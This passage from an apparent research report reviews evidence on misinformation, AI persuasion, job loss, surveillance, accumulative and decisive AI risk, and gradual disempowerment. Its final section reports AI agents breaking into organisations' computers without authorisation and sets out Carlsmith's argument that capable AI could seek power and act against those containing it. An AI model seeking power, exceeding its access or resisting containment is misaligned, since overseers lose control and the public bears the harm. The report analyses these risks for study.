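Seger (2023) argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising. She does not claim that epistemic security is unusually poor today or that threats to it will get much worse. A town can deal with a flood if a few hundred residents believe the warning, but stopping a fast pandemic may require hundreds of millions of people to change their behaviour within weeks. If such dangers become more common, a society can have too little epistemic security even though its newspapers are no worse than before.

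In September 2025 the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security convened 30 experts to develop four scenarios. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes one in which hostile states gradually undermine confidence in British banks. Small but real thefts from accounts come to light, and people online present them as evidence of a cover-up. Deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos or recordings) show trusted financial figures spreading alarm. Banking systems buckle as customers rush to withdraw their money, and when one bank needs help from the Treasury, people take this as proof of a general collapse.

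Each step has some precedent, but a scenario made of plausible steps can still be improbable. If there are six steps and each has a 50% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence has about a 1.6% chance of happening (0.5⁶). Seger writes that the scenario has not happened because the right factors have not yet coincided, but the same could be said of almost any disaster that has not happened. Workshops can show officials where they are unprepared, but can't establish how likely a scenario is.

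The precedents she cites also ended well short of collapse. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led Metro Bank customers to withdraw money, but the bank remained solvent. In 2024, after an attacker killed three girls in Southport, false stories about his identity helped set off riots against Muslims and migrants in many English towns. The authorities restored order within about a week.

### How much false information people see

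Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed measurements of exposure to online misinformation and found that it is low for most people in the United States and Western Europe. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian operatives reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but these posts made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. In the United States, Britain, France and Germany, untrustworthy websites received between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic from 2017 to 2021. Americans, however, estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

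A small minority sees most of this content:

| Content | Group | Group's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts, 2016 | 1% of users | 70% |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 80% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016–2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |
| Visits to untrustworthy websites, 2016 | The 20% of Americans with the most conservative information diets | 62% |

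A few thousand committed people can start a riot or storm a parliament, even though one per cent of voters can rarely decide an election. Budak and colleagues therefore want platforms and researchers to concentrate on the heaviest consumers of disinformation.

The low averages partly depend on how researchers define the problem. Most studies count visits to websites with bad reputations, which includes accurate articles on those sites and misses misleading ones from reputable outlets. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2024 that vaccine-sceptical links that Facebook's fact-checkers had not flagged reduced Americans' intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as the flagged falsehoods did, mainly because far more people saw them. Some of the unflagged links were mainstream news stories about a rare death after a vaccination. Such a story can be accurate, and so not misinformation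 by a strict definition, but still give readers a false impression of the risk.

There is much less evidence from other parts of the world, where exposure may well be higher. Only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing misleading content in 2020 went to countries other than the United States. *Misinformed about misinformation* adds that platforms are shutting down projects that share data with researchers, particularly in the Global South.

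### Experiments on social media in 2020

Exposure figures don't measure how the content affects people. Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran randomised experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of posts selected by an algorithm. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources and less from politically like-minded ones, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

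In an experiment with another 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed some of them about a third less content from like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election, while a comparison group left for one week. Their sample included about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users. Leaving Facebook may have reduced belief in false stories, but the effects on polarisation, turnout and the perceived legitimacy of the election were close to zero.

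These experiments are good evidence that a few weeks or months of a different feed do not transform political attitudes, but they are weaker evidence about a whole society. Each participant lived among people whose feeds had not changed, so the researchers could not detect an effect that works through neighbours, journalists or politicians. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the algorithm in the feed experiment was not the usual one. The experiments and the exposure review are also not fully independent, because Nyhan worked on both.

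### What AI adds to persuasion

The 2020 experiments predate chatbots that can argue with each person individually. In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported trials held before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which about 6,000 people talked with a model that argued for one of two leading candidates. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shifts were about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

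Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations across four experiments. In the first three, they rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked about it for around 14 minutes with either a person or a leading AI model, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, AI shifted attitudes by about 13 points, well ahead of every type of human persuader:

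| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. It lost its lead only when the researchers slowed it to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words and a delay of a minute and a half. Normally it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed.

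Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted attitude change better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. An operator who wanted to deceive people might therefore lose little by letting the system invent facts. But the participants argued about ordinary policies, and the experiments did not simulate a disinformation campaign.

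Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

It is also hard to get someone to spend 14 minutes in a political conversation without paying them. If a campaign did this with 2% of a country's voters, the average attitude among all voters would move by about 0.26 points at first and 0.04 points months later. That might decide a very close vote, but it would not destroy a society's trust. The calculation would change if people had such conversations every day. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

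### Belief, behaviour and institutions

Misinformation would have to change more than beliefs to lead to collapse. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes its effects as typically very large on beliefs and considerably smaller on attitudes. The link between belief and behaviour is weaker still. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* cites an average correlation of 0.17, which means that differences in belief account for only about 3% of the differences in behaviour (0.17² ≈ 0.03). People may accept a vaccine they think is dangerous because an employer insists, or never book an appointment for one they think is safe.

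In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour directly. Each of 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the average donation rose by about 21p after a conversation with AI and by about 7p after one with a professional canvasser. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected neither effect. Giving away a few pence is also a much smaller step than refusing a vaccine or ignoring an evacuation order.

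Some events outside the laboratory provide better evidence about serious decisions. Early in 2020, the Fox News presenter Sean Hannity played down COVID-19 for several weeks after his colleague Tucker Carlson began warning about it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that US counties where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson had more cases and deaths early in the pandemic. This fits Budak and colleagues' view that politicians and mainstream media often spread falsehoods to much larger audiences than people reach directly online.

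The evidence on climate mostly concerns opinions and minor actions. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites a meta-analysis in which conspiracy theories reduced support for climate policy, and an experiment in which misinformation made people less likely to sign a petition against global warming.

The best quantitative evidence that low trust weakens a society's response comes from COVID-19. In 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared infection rates in 177 countries. They estimated that the world might have had 13% fewer infections if trust in government had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark, and 40% fewer if trust in other people had been. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison between countries cannot prove. The comparison also cannot show how much misinformation had lowered trust.

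Most evidence about institutions comes from individual cases. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate, Călin Georgescu. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. Romania held a new election the following May, and its government continued to function.

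In the United States, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had questioned the safety of vaccines for years, became health secretary in 2025 and dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on their use. Doubts about vaccines reached the committee through a political appointment, even though most of the public did not share them.

COVID-19 also tested whether disinformation could lead to collapse. False claims circulated almost everywhere and probably caused many deaths, yet states survived and about 70% of the world's people received at least one dose of a vaccine. Similar errors would do more harm if the disease were deadlier.

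### Whether the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that generative AI would have at best modest effects on misinformation. People who want false stories can already find plenty, and attention is limited, so a greater supply may not increase consumption. Most people would never see the better fakes. AI could also improve reliable journalism, which has a far larger audience. By an estimate they cite, the increase in misinformation's appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than the increase for reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall.

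Their point about limited attention has held up. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted from AI did not happen. But their case for doubting AI's persuasive power now looks weaker. In 2023 they said it was unproven that AI would create more persuasive personalised content, and they considered it speculative that chatbots would befriend people and then mislead them. The newer trials show that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people in conversation, apparently owing more to the number of claims it makes than to personalisation.

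Ullrich Ecker and colleagues replied to the sceptics in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2025), arguing that misinformation is not negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions and that it affects important beliefs and behaviours. CREST's *Psychological interventions to combat misinformation* adds that even small effects on behaviour can matter at scale.

If false claims reduced vaccination from 80% to 79.5% in a country of 50 million adults, 250,000 fewer people would be vaccinated. A trial would need about 100,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, several times more than the Facebook experiments had. Small effects can matter more near a threshold. Measles outbreaks become more likely when vaccination coverage falls below about 95%, and coverage among American kindergarten children fell from 95.2% to 92.5% between the 2019–20 and 2024–25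 school years. Researchers have not established how much of that fall misinformation caused.

Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, accept that misinformation shapes which false beliefs people hold, but say this does not prove that it causes their behaviour. On this view, someone who already distrusts doctors would find a reason to refuse a vaccine even if nobody had claimed that vaccines cause autism. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, answer that distrust makes people more receptive to false claims, which can then deepen the distrust. The strength of this feedback remains uncertain.

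*Thinking clearly about misinformation* frames the question as a comparison between the real world and an otherwise identical one without misinformation. Researchers could approximate this by reducing the supply of false content in some towns but not in others, then tracking vaccination and voter turnout for several years. If misinformation is only a symptom, people would find substitutes and behave as before. Budak and colleagues report that when the far-right site Parler went offline in January 2021, consumption of fringe content moved to other sites and did not discernibly fall overall. If misinformation is also a cause, behaviour in the two groups of towns should gradually diverge. The trial would need to include heavy consumers and countries with weak news media, because even sceptics accept that the effects could be larger in these cases.

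Attitude trials may also miss some of the damage. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, argue that misinformation now serves to erode shared standards of truth as well as to mislead. Someone who concludes that nobody is trustworthy may not move towards either side of a policy question. Measuring this loss of trust would require tracking it over many years and separating the effects of false information from those of corruption or failed policies. Simon, Altay and Mercier note that excessive alarm about AI and misinformation can also reduce trust in accurate news.

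For now, disinformation seems more likely to worsen another crisis than to cause collapse on its own. Its clearest measured effects are on beliefs and on small or short-lived actions. Collapse would also require a severe shock and institutions too weak to recover from it.

### Lost entry-level work

AI systems can now do some of the tasks that employers used to give to beginners, such as simple programming and answering customers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after they accounted for firm-wide changes. Employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or growing.

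The pattern fits a loss of entry-level work to AI, but other explanations are possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024, ruling out average effects larger than about 1%. Both studies can be right, because firms may stop hiring beginners without cutting the pay or hours of existing staff. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found, in data on 285,000 US firms, that those adopting generative AI reduced junior employment mainly by hiring fewer people.

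Even if AI caused the whole 13% fall, the effect would be far short of collapse. If the affected group made up 2% of a country's workforce (an invented figure), the loss would be about 0.26% of all jobs. In 1933 around a quarter of American workers were unemployed, yet the state continued to govern. Unemployment in Germany was at least as severe and helped bring the Nazis to power. The German case shows that mass unemployment can contribute to a catastrophe by changing who controls a government, although it was not a collapse in the needs-based sense.

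Entry-level jobs also train the next generation of experts. If firms stop providing that training, they may later have too few people who can check an AI system's work or take over when it fails. Measuring such a shortage would require following careers for many years.

### Surveillance

Facial recognition lets a small police force search for thousands of people at once. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than 3 million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. These figures show how widely the police use the technology, but they do not measure whether it discourages people from protesting.

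The best measurement of that political effect comes from China and uses somewhat older data. In 2023 Martin Beraja and colleagues compared local records of unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after protests, and that when the weather later favoured protest, places that had bought more had less unrest. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because officials do not control the weather, but it cannot show whether the same would happen in a democracy with independent courts.

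Freedom House's 2025 review of 72 countries found that internet freedom had declined in 28 and improved in 17, but its scores combine surveillance with censorship, shutdowns and arrests, so they don't measure surveillance alone.

Surveillance has an even weaker link to collapse than job losses do, because it usually helps a government stay in control. It could make permanent disempowerment more likely if rulers became impossible to remove. It can also leave a government less able to respond to a crisis, because people who fear punishment stop reporting bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues, in a private online group, about a disease that turned out to be COVID-19.

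### Does talk of AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about future AI catastrophes distract from harms like these. A writer in The Wire Science asks why the people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to focus on existential risk. One suggested answer is that they would have to give up less to address a hypothetical threat than to address the harms AI already causes.

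Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used online survey experiments in the United States and Britain to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in every group remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

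The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. This may be why *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the distraction claim as simply untrue. But in the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded more narrowly that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

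Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, found that warnings about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. Concern rose when messages dealt with closer harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If these findings hold, people who want action on catastrophic risks have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

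None of this tests what happens to limited resources. A survey participant can express strong concern about both job losses and extinction, but a parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings, and a foundation cannot give the same money to two projects. A few headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Researchers would have to track hearings, laws, grants and news stories over several years to see whether attention to present harms fell when attention to catastrophe rose.

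## How smaller harms could add up to a collapse

None of the harms in the previous section comes close to causing a collapse alone. But some researchers think that many moderate losses can together reduce a society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb a shock and keep working. In their view, the society can then fail in a crisis that it would once have survived.

### How stresses combine

In 2015 Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues described three ways a "synchronous failure" can develop. A stress can build up unnoticed for years and then break out suddenly, several stresses can peak together, or one failure can set off a cascade. They thought the growing scale of human activity, closer connections and declining diversity made such failures more likely. The older term "polycrisis", which Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used in the 1990s, refers to crises whose causes are so entangled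 that together they do more harm than they would separately.

Closer connections between societies make each one less likely to collapse, but if they do collapse, they are likely to collapse together.

The global financial crisis of 2007–2008 combined a slow build-up with a fast cascade. US lenders had given mortgages to many people who were unlikely to repay them, and banks packaged the loans into securities and sold them to investors around the world. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh adds that banks had reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. This did little visible harm at first, because a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another.

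Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, held roughly $30 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so losing just over 3% of the assets' value could wipe out that capital. After Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, banks could not tell which bank would fail next, and many stopped lending to one another. Those that needed cash sold assets, which lowered prices and weakened every other bank that held the same assets.

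In 2009 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that the initial losses on the risky mortgages were about $250 billion and that the resulting loss of world output was about $4.7 trillion, nearly twenty times as much. Rescuing the banks also left some governments less able to respond to the next emergency. Ireland's public debt rose from about 24% of its annual output in 2007 to about 120% in 2012. The crisis is good evidence that connected systems can amplify a modest loss, but states kept functioning, so it isn't evidence that this process leads to collapse.

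### Climate, AI and other stresses together

Suppose, with invented figures, that a severe drought and a major cyberattack on the power grid each have a 5% chance of happening in any year. If they are independent, both will happen in the same year about once in 400 years. But an attacker can choose to strike during a drought. If the chance of an attack rises to 20% in a drought year, both will happen in the same year about once a century.

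AI could also link systems that used to fail separately. If hospitals, ports and food suppliers all rely on the same AI model, one fault could disrupt them together, perhaps during a heatwave that is already straining them. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's conventional security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Almost all the computers were working again within ten days, but a longer failure during a drought or war could be far more damaging.

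Some interactions between AI and climate stress reduce risk. AI can produce weather forecasts quickly and cheaply, which gives farmers and emergency services more time to prepare. Nobody has measured whether the harmful or the helpful interactions are stronger.

### The accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI, contrasting two hypotheses about how it could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

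In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each disrupt only some institutions and communities. These disruptions spread and reinforce one another, while society becomes less able to correct them. None of the systems has to be superintelligent or hostile. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but dangerous in total. The decisive hypothesis instead starts with a single system that can reach almost every part of society and becomes harder to stop with each resource it acquires.

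She starts from harms that researchers usually classify as ethical or social:

- AI systems manipulate people or produce false information.
- Criminals and hostile states use AI in attacks.
- Personal data leaks out.
- Biased systems discriminate.
- Surveillance erodes rights and trust.
- Automation displaces workers, and training AI uses large amounts of energy.

Researchers often treat these harms as separate from existential risk. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said the researcher Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation hides the possibility that smaller harms could develop into existential ones.

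Other researchers have adopted her distinction but list different harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists epistemic erosion, concentration of power, mass unemployment, value lock-in and enfeeblement, which is the loss of human skills through dependence on AI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) focuses on harms that develop through repeated interactions between users and AI. It argues that these harms receive less attention than a sudden catastrophe because there may be no single event that clearly breaches a safety requirement.

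### The "perfect storm" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost every activity. Personalised propaganda and fabricated recordings have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching.

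Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Universal basic income has fallen short because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technologies and currencies. Automated trading makes markets even less stable.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts bring down the already fragile markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to cooperate, which slows repairs. AI systems in healthcare and communications start making serious errors because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

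A trigger ends the gradual phase by straining all the weakened systems at once. In principle it can be modest, but the trigger in this scenario is a simultaneous blackout on three continents, which could be a catastrophe even in a healthy society if it lasted long enough. The loss of 40% of jobs is also a major disruption. The scenario shows how harms might reinforce one another, but not that small harms and an ordinary shock would be enough. It could show that only if a society without the earlier damage would survive the same attack.

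Kasirzadeh's argument also requires the collapse to be irreversible, but her scenario shows only that it could be. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that any case for an existential catastrophe has to explain why the options for recovery are permanently lost. The accumulative route could still lead to a global collapse even if recovery remained possible.

### A reserve with and without repair

Earlier losses can make a society less able to survive a shock. In an invented example, a society has a reserve of 100 units, representing spare money, stored food, trained staff and public trust. A severe shock uses up 60 units, and the society collapses if it has fewer than that. With its full reserve, it would survive with 40 units left, but it would collapse if smaller harms had already used up more than 40.

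Now suppose that six minor losses of 10 units each come before the shock. If the society repairs 8 units of damage between one loss and the next, its reserve after n losses is

R = 100 − 10n + 8(n − 1).

After six losses the reserve is 80 units, so the society survives the shock with 20 left. Without repair, the reserve would be only 40 and the shock would destroy the society. If the society could repair 10 units after each loss, the losses would never accumulate.

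The danger is harder to see when the harms also weaken the society's ability to repair. In the table's last column, the society can repair 12 units after the first loss, 11 after the second, and so on, though its reserve can never exceed 100.

| Losses so far | Reserve with no repair | Reserve with steady repair | Reserve with declining repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 70 | 86 | 90 |
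| 6 | 40 | 80 | 87 |
| 9 | 10 | 74 | 75 |
| 12 | 0 | 68 | 54 |

For the first nine losses, the society with declining repair looks at least as healthy as the one with steady repair. After the twelfth, it can no longer survive the shock. Many of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario could have this effect, because distrust, lost skills and quarrels between governments all make repair harder.

Real societies have more than one kind of reserve. Money cannot always replace trust, and a country with full granaries may still be vulnerable to a bank run.

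### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different slow route, in which people lose influence as AI replaces their labour and participation. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even dictators depend on people in this way, since their police could refuse to shoot.

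If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep employing people will fall behind their competitors. In the United States, about 60% of output currently goes to pay for labour. As that share falls, strikes lose their force and governments depend less on taxing their citizens' wages. Culture could change too, as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power.

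Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose that people direct all spending today, and that output then triples while their share of spending falls to half. They would be relatively disempowered, because they would have lost control of half the economy even though they could buy 50% more than before. If their share fell to 10%, they would be absolutely disempowered, because they could buy only 30% of what they used to. Many might then go without necessities in a booming economy.

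Relative disempowerment might not look like a collapse, because output grows, crime may fall, public services may improve and elections continue. Wages are not a reliable warning either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Absolute disempowerment would be a collapse under the needs-based definition if it affected most people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path to it from widespread use of AI, through the loss of viable jobs, to people being unable to afford to survive, which does not require the final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

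Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and distributing the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would protect people's incomes but make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. They compare such a state to today's "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can often ignore their citizens. The comparison is useful but inconclusive, because political scientists disagree about how far oil money keeps autocrats in power, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

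### Thresholds, adaptation and storytelling

Kasirzadeh leaves the value of any critical threshold for damage to later work. A supporter can therefore explain every year without a collapse by saying that society has not yet reached the threshold. A threshold could still exist even if nobody knows its value, and bank regulators set minimum capital requirements without knowing exactly when a bank will fail. But regulators can measure a bank's capital, and there is no agreed measure of a society's resilience.

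Another objection is that societies adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including only the feedbacks that make matters worse. People who lose work or freedom organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Countries also have different laws and welfare systems, so they are unlikely to follow the same path. Jedlička expects AI to produce branching futures with open conflict, and thinks fear of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before anyone builds it.

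He somewhat overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes temporary recoveries, and she notes that stabilising feedbacks may keep an escalating process in check until it passes a threshold. But her 2040 scenario includes no successful reform. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that AI-assisted police could predict and suppress it, and that growing corporate wealth could shape policy and public opinion.

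The history of protest does not settle the question either. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and warns that societies may not correct themselves in the future just because they did in the past. Conflict could produce better laws, or it could add to the damage. The adaptation objection is therefore a strong argument against a smooth, inevitable decline, but a weaker one against the possibility of collapse.

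Another problem is that almost any harm can be fitted into an accumulative story. The five groups in MISTER allow 20 possible causal links from one group to another, and a writer can find a plausible example for most of them. Kasirzadeh responds to the related objection that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, arguing that complexity makes it more realistic and shows where monitoring is needed. But a realistic account can still be untestable, so researchers need evidence for the direction and strength of each link, and should look just as hard for harms that cancel out or fade.

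Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that earlier societies collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She argues that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly. But it also showed how connections can help a society recover, since researchers shared data and manufacturers supplied vaccines across borders.

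### Why small accidents may not prompt action

Vredenburgh uses the distinction to criticise an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne about how humanity might survive AI. In one of their scenarios, technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. Vredenburgh replies that what she calls "aggregative" risk would remain, since widespread use of less capable systems could still make society fragile.

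Cappelen and colleagues also think that a serious accident might persuade governments to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh finds this less convincing for harms that accumulate, because a connected system can absorb failures until shortly before it breaks. In finance, for example, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed in 1998, and 14 banks contributed about $3.6 billion to rescue it. Two years later, Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation.

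Nor does she think that the precautionary principle, which advises against choices with a sufficient chance of very serious harm, would necessarily help. Its advice depends on how many choices officials consider together. If each of 1,000 uses of AI independently had a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, every one of them might look acceptable, but the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

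### Measurements that would test the hypothesis

After the 2008 crisis, central banks made greater use of stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a shock such as a deep recession. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests of how vulnerable social systems are to AI. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for a day and record how long staff took to restore normal care. If this took longer each year, the hospital would be losing its ability to cope without AI.

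Recovery times could also provide an early warning for larger systems. Marten Scheffer, who led the study of ageing states, explained with colleagues in 2009 that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Researchers could track how quickly electricity supplies, hospital waiting times or trust in government return to normal after comparable shocks. This method would miss a collapse caused by a single enormous shock, which can overwhelm a system that is nowhere near a tipping point.

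To test whether harms reinforce one another, researchers would have to compare their combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that a power cut alone reduces a city's output by 10 units and a wave of false rumours alone reduces it by 4. A combined loss of 14 would mean that the harms only add up, while a loss of 25 would mean that their interaction accounts for 11. Kasirzadeh proposes simulating such feedbacks and checking the simulations against historical data and controlled experiments. A good fit to the past would not be enough, because runs of the World3 model with the same history can produce very different futures.

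Gradual disempowerment has to be measured differently. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much these systems spend without supervision. They would also track how much widely consumed culture people still create. These figures would show whether AI was replacing people, but researchers would also need to measure whether governments and firms had become less responsive to what people want.

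Countries will adopt AI at different speeds, so researchers can compare them. The accumulative hypothesis would gain support if countries with more AI-related harm recovered more slowly from similar storms, bank failures or epidemics, after allowing for wealth and the quality of government. If, over many years, these countries recovered just as quickly as others, the harms would probably not be accumulating in the way Kasirzadeh fears.

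## Advanced AI: arguments, experiments and incidents

The decisive AI route, unlike the accumulative one, needs no long build-up of smaller harms. The argument for it has four stages: companies build very capable systems, some of these systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, those systems gain power, and people fail to stop them.

Nobody has observed the whole sequence, but researchers can test parts of it. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision, broke into real organisations' computers without authorisation.

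### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises. He gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, then multiplied these to get the chance that all six hold.

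| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable systems that plan strategically become feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
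| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses "very capable" to mean better than the best people at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, engineering, hacking or political strategy. The systems must also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

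He expects some of these systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. A system designed to maximise a company's profits could do so more effectively with more money, more computing capacity and less interference from its operators, so it could seek power without any hostility towards people. Unlike a leaking nuclear plant, such a system could act against the people trying to contain it.

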